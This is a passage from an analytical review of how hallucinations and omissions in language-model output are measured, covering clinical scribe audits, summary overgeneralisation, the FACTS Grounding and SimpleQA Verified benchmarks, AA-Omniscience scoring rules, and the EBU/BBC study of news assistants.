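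In one of Savkov and colleagues' examples, the checklist records an allergy to aspirin and, separately, that the patient feels sick when she takes it. The generated note included the allergy but omitted the sickness. Nausea is a common side effect of aspirin and usually isn't an allergy, so the missing detail would have helped a later doctor judge how seriously to take the word "allergy".

### Major errors in notes by GPT-4

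Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) carried out a much larger check in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, most of which tested a different prompt or procedure, with 25 consultations in each. GPT-4, now an old model, wrote nearly all of the resulting 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

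| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999, in the notes | 49,590, in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but a note is more likely to contain a major omission than a major hallucination, because major omissions were more than three times as common. The two percentages obscure this because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. The transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences, many of them presumably greetings and small talk that no note should contain.

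Telling the model what to include seemed to reduce omissions. One revised prompt included instructions to record all important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions in the 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and minor ones from 114 to 74. The prompt changed in other ways too, so these instructions may not have caused the drop. Having the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note increased major omissions to 47.

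Asgari and colleagues also report that their best prompts led to fewer errors than doctors make, based on the 2022 counts. But they compare major errors alone with counts that included non-critical ones. With minor omissions included, the revised prompt left 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is close to the 3.9 in the doctors' notes. The two studies also defined omissions differently. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus, which makes a scribe. They compared prompts on the same consultations they used to improve them, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

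### Scribes in use

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI-drafted notes from their own appointments. An omission was anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included without the AI. For each type of error, physicians rated the potential harm from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

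Omissions affected 18% of the drafts and hallucinations 11.5%, but only seven omissions got a 4 or 5, compared with nine hallucinations. One draft rated 5 didn't mention a CT scan that the physician had discussed. A draft that mentioned the patient's ability to use a computer got a 1, so these physicians did penalise irrelevant details.

Taylor and colleagues combine the ratings into a quality score. Each of four error types (hallucinations, omissions, misplaced information and bias) contributes

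1 − 0.2 × severity

and the maximum total is 4. A draft whose only fault is an omission with a severity of 5 therefore scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A draft with three different types of error, each with a severity of 2, scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.8. The more dangerous draft gets the better score. Weighting errors by severity doesn't help much if the total lets good marks elsewhere make up for a dangerous error, so it is more useful to know that 5.3% of the drafts had an error rated 4 or 5.

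Those ratings are for errors that nobody corrects. In practice a physician reviews the draft, but *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that omissions are harder to catch. A physician can delete a wrong statement on reading it, but has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing. The 2022 study fits this argument, since the time doctors took to correct a note correlated more strongly with its omissions (0.77) than with its incorrect statements (0.54). In the trial at Davis, physicians made no changes to 15% of the 960 drafts with editing data.

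*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) compared three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. A language model searched the 565 notes for possible errors. Two models tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important enough to check, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 findings, some of them duplicates, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

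The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription and nothing about allergies. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer, and the note listed an allergy to aspirin. Inventing an allergy can be as dangerous as omitting one, because a doctor who believed this note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

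Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues think different review standards could explain a gap this large. They tested this on about a fifth of the notes. The harsher of the two models confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes had an error.

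The strict instruction allowed the models to dismiss errors as immaterial, so judgments about importance affected the error count before anyone rated the severity of the remaining errors. Clinicians reviewed 13 dismissed errors that the models themselves had rated important, and thought all 13 were genuine.

Other figures in this field probably depend on the standard in the same way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, gives reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

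### Omissions that make a claim stronger

Omitting a whole fact makes a summary less complete, but omitting part of a fact can also change the meaning of what remains. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day. The note omitted the word "two" and gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times daily, which is half the maximum the clinician had advised.

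When a summary of medical research omits something, it is often a limit on the finding, and the claim becomes broader. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for such patients, omitting the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. An evaluator with a checklist would record three omissions, but the summary also fails an entailment test, because its claim doesn't follow from the trial's conclusion.

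Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of change:

- A general statement replaces one about a particular group or quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- The present tense replaces the past, so that a result about the people in the study seems to hold for everyone now.
- A recommendation replaces a description of what the researchers found.

The study covered 4,900 summaries from ten models, which are no longer current. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one broad conclusion of these kinds when four of the models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts. Such conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves.

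| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They also compared models with experts who summarise medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

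These figures overstate how often a reader would be misled. If an abstract reports that drinking coffee "did not" lead to significantly more irregular heartbeats and the summary changes this to "does not", that counts as an overgeneralisation, just as the dulaglutide summary does. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad claims are justified, but didn't check which ones were. Grading the overgeneralisations by severity would have distinguished the change of tense from the claim that a drug is safe.

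### Who should set the weights

The studies of medical notes mostly relied on clinicians to judge which errors were important, but the questions put to them differed. Moramarco and colleagues asked about legal liability, and Asgari and colleagues asked about diagnosis and treatment. An error can harm a patient without leading to a lawsuit, so answers to the two questions won't always match.

In the hotel summaries at trivago, Schmidtová and colleagues graded errors by whether a client would complain. Statements that contradicted the hotel's description most often had a high business impact, followed by statements that nobody could check against it. As an automatic judge, Gemma 3 came closest to the mix of error types that humans found, but it flagged too few uncheckable statements, so a company that relied on it would underestimate a kind of error that can hurt its business.

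The grades cover only what a summary contains. The highlights are meant to be positive, and Schmidtová and colleagues mainly checked whether the description supported each one. A set of highlights that left out building work next door could therefore pass without an error, even though the omission would matter to guests.

Readers of medical notes also have different needs. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, a small study, psychologists rated AI notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, possibly because they wanted more about the patient's circumstances. Fox and colleagues list 16 findings in which a note left out advice about staying off work or a sick note. The reviewing models rated only three of these as highly important, but a patient who needs to prove to an employer that the absence was on medical advice might rate them all higher.

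Asking several people reduces the dependence on any one person's judgement. In *HighRES* (2019), a method for evaluating summaries, several judges each highlight what matters in the source, up to the number of words the summary should have. An evaluator could then weight each fact by the share of judges who highlighted it. But if only one doctor in five recognises a symptom as a sign of a rare disease, the symptom gets a weight of only 0.2, even though that doctor may be right.

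Another option is to treat whatever the clinician wrote in the real note as important. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* measures recall this way. The clinicians' notes averaged 19.1 claims, and the generated notes averaged 36.9. This method avoids the work of writing a checklist, but it treats a doctor's omissions as correct and can penalise a scribe for missing something that was never in the recording.

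A more general objection is that expressing value judgements as numerical weights hides them. Suppose a consultation has three critical facts and six non-critical ones. Scribe A leaves out one critical fact, and scribe B leaves out four non-critical ones.

| Weight of a critical fact | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| 5 | 16/21 = 0.76 | 17/21 = 0.81 |

Which scribe is better depends on whether one critical omission is worse than four minor ones, and medical knowledge alone isn't enough to decide that. Someone who saw only the final scores wouldn't know that anyone had made this judgement.

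The objection is sound, but it also applies to unweighted recall, which gives an allergy the same weight as a remark about parking. Evaluators can mostly address it by publishing the weights and the number of omissions in each class, so that readers can apply their own weights. They can also check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking, as they do here. Some omissions may not belong in an average at all. A hospital could decide that no number of well-recorded minor details makes up for a missing allergy, and reject any scribe that omits allergies too often.

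## Answering a question from a supplied document

When someone asks a question about a document, the question determines which facts the answer needs, so nobody has to weight the facts by importance. A patient who asks whether a leaflet permits alcohol with a medicine needs only the line about alcohol. As with a summary, the document should entail the answer. The answer also has to settle the question, but it doesn't have to entail the document.

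Suppose the document is a short news item that Liu and colleagues invented. TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blames supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the shares fall 8%. A reader asks what Smith blamed and how far the shares fell. The first four answers below are possible replies to that question, and the last is a reply to a question about how many people TechCorp employs.

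| Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|
| Supported and sufficient | "She blamed supply chain disruptions in Southeast Asia, and the shares fell 8%." |
| Supported but incomplete | "The shares fell 8%." |
| Unsupported | "She blamed a strike in Vietnam, and the shares fell 8%." |
| Wrongly declined | "The article doesn't give her explanation." |
| Rightly declined | "The article doesn't give the number of employees." |

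Whether a model is right to decline to answer depends on the document. "The article doesn't give her explanation" is a claim about the article that a reader can check. The line between a sufficient answer and an incomplete one is less clear. "Supply chain disruptions" without the region might satisfy a casual reader but not an investor who owns factories in Vietnam.

### The FACTS Grounding benchmark

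*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Google DeepMind built for this task. It has 1,719 prompts, and the organisers keep half of them secret so that developers can't train on them. Each prompt contains a document from the web, a human-written request, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law. They average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000.

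One prompt in the test pairs a text about federal prosecutions over medical marijuana with the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" Another pairs an article about robots that clean skyscraper windows with a question about how they work and what they mean for human window cleaners. According to Google DeepMind (2024), 31.6% of the requests are for facts and 29.7% are to find and summarise information, so the test overlaps with summarisation. Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or creative writing.

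Several language models judge each response in two stages:

1. They decide whether it addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate.
2. They decide whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate.

Without the first stage, a model could score well by giving vague answers. One sample request asks for the main reasons that a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the evasive answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this answer, but it tells the reader nothing new. "x is a restaurant" had perfect precision because it also said very little. In the first published results, the first stage lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from first place to second.

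The first stage is lenient, though. In the original version, a response failed it only if all three judges agreed that it should. The judges were also little better than a fixed guess. On 450 test responses, each matched the human label 67–70% of the time, and always giving the most common label would have matched about two thirds of the time. A supported but incomplete answer therefore probably gets full marks unless it is blatantly evasive.

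### What the scores mean

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. These are some of the scores from December 2025. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

| Model | Accurate responses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
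| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points less than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored less than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the best model does not necessarily mislead its readers a quarter of the time. Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with people on 320 responses, and their published rates imply the following counts.

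| Judge | Accepted, of 252 supported responses | Rejected, of 68 unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 |

People found that 79% of the 320 responses were fully supported by the document, while the two model judges, Gemini and GPT-5, gave an average of 70%. Gemini missed more than half of the unsupported responses. GPT-5 caught two thirds of them but also rejected more than a quarter of the supported ones. If the judges are equally harsh on other responses, a model that scores 70% gives fully supported responses somewhat more often than its score suggests.

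Scores from the two versions also can't be compared, because the judges are different. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original version, nearly 14 points more than the same model family scored with the new judges. The preview may have differed slightly from the final model, but the prompts were the same.

### When the document does not contain the answer

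FACTS Grounding can't show whether models decline when they should, because its authors wanted only requests that the document could satisfy.

Declining becomes harder when a system has several documents and only one of them is useful. *Dehallucinating Parallel Context Extension for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ma, An and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the question is who Alice's grandfather is. The system reads each document separately and accepts the answer the model is most confident in. But the model may confidently guess "Wendy" from a useless document, and the system then accepts that guess. Or the model may be most confident, after reading a useless document, that the answer is unknown, so the system declines even though another document contains the answer.

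Ma and colleagues tried to prevent both errors in Mistral 7B, a small model. To reduce guessing, they trained it on 19,000 examples, some of which paired a question with an unrelated text. For those, the correct output was a special rejection marker. To reduce wrongful declining, they measured how much each document changed the model's prediction compared with having no document at all. The system then chose the document with the lowest value of

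H − β × Δ

where H is the model's uncertainty after reading the document, Δ is the change in its prediction, and β sets how much the change counts. A useless document changes little, so it gets a poor value even if the model is certain. The system also penalised documents that the model had rejected.

The tests used three collections of questions about long documents. The table shows the average overlap with the correct answers, as an F1 score out of 100.

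| Method | 5 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents at once | 21.6 | 18.6 | 16.6 |
| Separately, most certain answer wins | 19.5 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Separately, with both changes | 24.8 | 24.3 | 23.9 |

With both changes, extra useless documents did hardly any harm. Part of the drop for the method in the first row happened because it had to cut text from the middle when the documents were too long. The experiment shows that a model can learn to reject a useless document, but one document always contained the answer, so it doesn't show that the model will decline to answer when all of them are useless. The model is also very weak by current standards.

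Cheng and colleagues provide newer figures for systems that search for their own documents. In another part of their test, models had a web search tool to help them answer 1,884 questions. Three people had confirmed that each question's stored answer was the only correct one.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
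| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% |

Every question had an answer, but a model was still right to decline if its searches found nothing useful. In that case, the fault was in the search. GPT-4.1 rarely declined and was wrong about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.5, so it probably should have declined some of the questions it got wrong.

Assistants that people use for news hardly ever decline to answer. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. In one clearly wrong refusal, Microsoft's Copilot declined to discuss a major Norwegian criminal case that the country's public broadcaster had covered extensively.

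The study also found assistants partly declining to answer by wrongly claiming that a broadcaster had no information on a subject it had published articles about. Perplexity, an AI search service, made a different mistake when a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on the broadcaster's site, but answered that "according to" the site he had not. A document that doesn't mention an event doesn't show whether it happened, so Perplexity should have said that the site had no information about it.

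### Freedonia

The document can also conflict with what the user believes or with information the model learned in training. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves Wikipedia text explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has two million people.

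To judge this answer, Liu and colleagues first specify a conflict policy, a rule for which source wins when sources disagree. Here the retrieved text overrides both the model's memory and the rest of the prompt, including the user's premise. They then classify each claim:

- "The capital is Freedstadt" is false.
- "Freedstadt is on the eastern coast" is false.
- "Freedonia has two million people" is unknown, because the text gives no population for the fictional country.

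Under this definition, one false claim makes the answer a hallucination. An unknown claim does not, so an answer that gave only the population would not count as one. That answer would still fail FACTS Grounding, which requires every claim to have support from the document. The distinction between the two claims is also hard to defend, since a country with no real capital has no real population either.

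In this example the document is right and the user is wrong. A model that remembered the film would agree with the document. The document would conflict with that memory if the system had instead retrieved a spoof travel guide that names Freedstadt as the capital. Whether "The capital is Freedstadt" counts as an error would then depend on the policy.

| Which source wins | With the Wikipedia text | With the spoof guide |
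|---|---|---|
| The document | false | true |
| The real world | false | false |
| The user's premise | unknown | true |

In the last row, Freedonia counts as a real place, as someone writing a story might want. It is then possible to answer the question from the guide, but not from the Wikipedia text.

### Obeying the document or pointing out its error

When a document conflicts with what a model learned in training, there are good reasons to follow the document. It may be newer than the training data, or it may be a private record the model has never seen. Someone who asks about the terms of a contract wants the terms as written, even if they contain a mistake. A reader can also check an answer against a document, but not against a model's memory. FACTS Grounding forbids the use of outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document.

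The case for pointing out the error is that most people who ask for a country's capital want to know the actual capital, and they may never open the document. An answer that faithfully repeats the spoof guide leaves them with a false belief, so Reiter would call it a hallucination.

A model can often answer from the document and add a warning. Whether the warning is acceptable in FACTS Grounding depends on its wording. The instructions for two of the original judges exempted disclaimers from needing support, so "this page may be a joke" could pass. "Freedonia is fictional" would probably fail, because it is a fact from outside the guide. Failing it is fair in a test whose prompts forbid outside facts, but the same rule would be bad for an assistant that answers the public. The worst option is to correct the document silently, as with the changed date of the Battle of White Mountain, because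 the reader will assume that the corrected fact came from the document.

Sun and colleagues found that such conflicts matter more in question answering than in copying. The broadcasters' study has examples of errors in both directions.

In May 2025, the month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that he was the current pope. The EBU and BBC's companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), notes that the source ChatGPT cited had the correct information. Copilot gave another broadcaster the date of Francis's death but still named him as the current pope. These answers look as if the assistants relied on old knowledge instead of the documents, but the answers alone can't confirm this.

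Copilot made the opposite mistake about NATO. It told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This matched the CBC article it cited, but the article was from 2023, and Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. If answers are judged only by whether they match the document, the one about NATO is correct and the one about the pope is an error, yet both misinform the reader. A model could have avoided the NATO error without outside knowledge of the alliance, by comparing the article's date with the date of the question.

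### When the assistant finds its own documents

The EBU and BBC study shows how often these and other errors occur. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use their broadcaster's material where possible. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

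| Problem | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Perplexity reported that a German news service had called Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian, but the cited page didn't contain this |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | Gemini stated that US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", when they were a punishment for inaction over fentanyl trafficking |
| Missing context | 14% | ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analysed" weather events, but researchers had analysed only 29 of them in detail |
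| Added opinion | 6% of answers that referred to the broadcaster's material | ChatGPT attributed the word "simplistic" to a Belgian broadcaster that hadn't used it |

A missing detail can matter a lot even when the question is narrow, as the weather example shows. The answer suggests that climate change played a part in 11% of the events, but the share was 86% among those the researchers had examined closely. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, about twice the rate of the other assistants, and its answers were the shortest.

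Sourcing problems explain most of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, but 72% of Gemini's answers had sourcing problems. It often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" with no link, or with a link to a different organisation.

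A claim with a bad citation may still be true. FACTS Grounding would count it as unsupported, while someone who cares only about the facts might accept it. But a reader would have to check it, and the journalists reported that checking one answer could take hours.

The EBU and BBC acknowledge that asking assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material may have caused some of the false attributions. Gemini might make fewer when the question doesn't mention a broadcaster. The evaluators also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants use their content. I therefore put more weight on the 20% for accuracy than on the headline figure of 45%.

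A system that searches for its own documents can also choose a bad one and report its contents accurately. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article and said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini answered a question about Musk's salute by citing jokes from a French comedy programme as evidence. FACTS Grounding would not detect either error, because it supplies the document and tests only whether the answer follows from it.

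The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In its own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. The first test mostly used paid versions, so the comparison may understate the progress.

Today's more capable assistants still have this problem. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had repeated false claims circulating online. The chatbots did so both before and after Full Fact published articles about those claims, so putting a correct document on the web did not reliably prevent the error.

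## Answering a question from memory

An assistant that has no document and doesn't search for one has to answer from what the model learned in training. One test question asks for the day, month and year in which the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born (24 June 1896). The model's only input is the question, and questions don't entail anything. This one presupposes that Racim was an Algerian artist, but an answer need not repeat that.

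That leaves van Deemter's replacement questions, whether the answer is true and whether it is informative enough. Of his original types, only tautology and self-contradiction still apply, because they are defined by the output alone.

| Answer | True? | Informative enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "24 June 1896" | yes | yes |
| "In the nineteenth century" | yes | no, because the question asks for a day |
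| "24 June 1986" | no | it would be if it were true |
| "In June or in some other month" | yes, whatever the facts (a tautology) | no |
| "On 24 June 1896, in May" | no, whatever the facts (a self-contradiction) | no |
| "I don't know" | yes, if the model doesn't know | no |

The second column is easy to fill in here because the question specifies how exact the answer must be. An evaluator would have much less guidance if the question were "Who was Mohammed Racim?"

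### Correct, wrong or not attempted

The question about Racim comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 questions selected from an older OpenAI test of 4,326. The older test had some wrong stored answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. A language model compares each response with the stored answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

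The grader's instructions show how informative an answer must be. If a paper has about 120,000 citations, "more than 50k" is true but counts as not attempted, just like "I don't know". For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone counts as incorrect. Nothing in that answer is literally false, but a reader would take it for the complete list. Naming Malia and expressing uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted.

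The grader ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the stored answer, so a response with Racim's correct birthday and an invented account of his childhood would get full marks. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can recall one fact, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will answer truthfully in conversation.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test more specialised knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and add a grade for partially correct answers. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. They tell models in the prompt to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

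### When a guess is worth making

If a test rewards only correct answers, a model should always guess, since a guess may be right and "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes a scoring rule that removes this incentive. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and states it in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

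If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60% confident, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses only 1 point, so the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the model should answer.

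The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, meaning that it is right about 60% of the time when it is 60% confident. An overconfident model would keep answering and losing points. The evaluator also has to choose t. A threshold of 0.3 might be acceptable for a quiz, but hardly anyone would accept it for a drug dose.

The main score in AA-Omniscience corresponds to t = 0.5. It subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones, divides the result by the number of questions, and multiplies by 100. Haas and colleagues use an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions that a model got right with the share of its attempts that were right. The two scores can rank models differently, as the results for three models from 2025 show. The last two columns apply Kalai and colleagues' rule to the published percentages and give points per 100 questions.

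| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 39.9 | −19.7 | −138.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |

F1 puts GPT-4.1 well ahead of Claude Opus 4, although Claude was right in 54% of its attempts and GPT-4.1 in only 40%. With a penalty of even one point, Claude comes out ahead. At t = 0.75, a program that always replied "I don't know" would beat all three. (That column is a little unfair, since nobody had warned the models about such a penalty.)

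The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions with a different aim. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the share of correct answers, and since August 2026 its prompt has told models not to abstain. This is a fair way to measure how much a model knows. But a wrong answer under that prompt is a guess that the evaluator asked for, and the score doesn't show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

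### Knowing more or guessing less

When Jackson and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

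Even on this harder set, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, the highest on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. Claude Opus 5.5 is second with 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. The list slightly predates Claude Fable 5.2. The published figures for two of these models are enough to work out roughly how they reached their scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Score |
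|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude gave more correct answers than any other model on the list, but it also gave over four times as many wrong ones as Gemini. Which is more useful depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude scores higher if the penalty is less than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35. At a threshold of 0.75, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude close to zero, although both might answer differently if the prompt stated the threshold.

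Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct. Claude's rate is about 69% (22 out of 32), although only 22% of its responses were wrong. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. This test makes up 15% of the company's overall index of model ability, with 10 points for correct answers and 5 for a low hallucination rate, so that model would still get a third of the test's credit.

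A model may also have seen the test questions and their answers in training. Epoch AI suspects this of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Such exposure is probably not a big problem for AA-Omniscience, because 86 models scored almost the same on its public questions as on its private ones.

### Finding the errors in longer answers

Most answers contain more than a date or a name, and no answer key covers every claim they might make, so people have to find the errors. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a collection of answers by 38 language models in 14 languages. The organisers wrote questions based on Wikipedia pages and picked answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. Annotators then highlighted the parts that Wikipedia did not support.

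The overlap between the annotators' highlights ranged from 0.87 for Italian to 0.49 for English, where 1 means that everyone highlighted the same characters. For Chinese it was 0.58. More people annotated the English and Chinese answers, which lowers this measure, but Vázquez and colleagues found that this didn't explain the whole difference.

People who only highlight text may miss errors because they never see a correct answer. Van Deemter and three colleagues therefore had people rewrite the answers. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues (not the group that invented the Freedonia example) gave 150 of the Chinese answers to 40 participants. Each participant corrected 15 answers, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts, which produced four rewrites of each answer, or 600 in all. A token counted as hallucinated if enough participants had deleted or replaced it.

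| Share of people who had to agree | Tokens per answer, highlighting | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Agreement was also higher for rewriting (0.756) than for highlighting (0.462). Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps people more focused and helps them find more hallucinations.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the table counts tokens rather than separate errors, and a person who rewrites a sentence may delete words that were not wrong. In one example, the answer names *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film as director and adds that the film won the Palme d'Or at Cannes. A participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. That sentence was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, but it no longer belonged in the answer after the title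 changed.

The instructions also differed, in that Mu-SHROOM annotators had to highlight as few characters as possible and were encouraged to be conservative. Up to six of them worked on each Chinese answer, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four.

The agreement score for highlighting is also oddly low. Liu and colleagues measure the share of pairs of people who treated a token the same way, so people who decided each token by coin toss would score about 0.5. Perhaps they left out the tokens that nobody highlighted, on which everyone agreed. If so, the comparison understates how much people agreed when highlighting.

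Rewriting seems to have caught some obvious errors that highlighting missed. One answer about a director's films broke down into nonsense, including the phrase "18% White" after a title. All four participants who rewrote the answer removed the nonsense, but a few of the original annotators had not highlighted it.

Whether people find an error also depends on what they know. Participants without a background in computing deleted about 25% more tokens than those with one. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that most of the non-computing participants had studied the humanities, which helped with questions about history and art. People didn't find more errors with GPT-4o than with Google.

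### Making the model cite its sources

Another way to check a long answer is to require a source for every factual claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about law, research papers and medical guidelines. After each first answer, a language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions. An automatic judge then looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if its cited source didn't exist or didn't support it.

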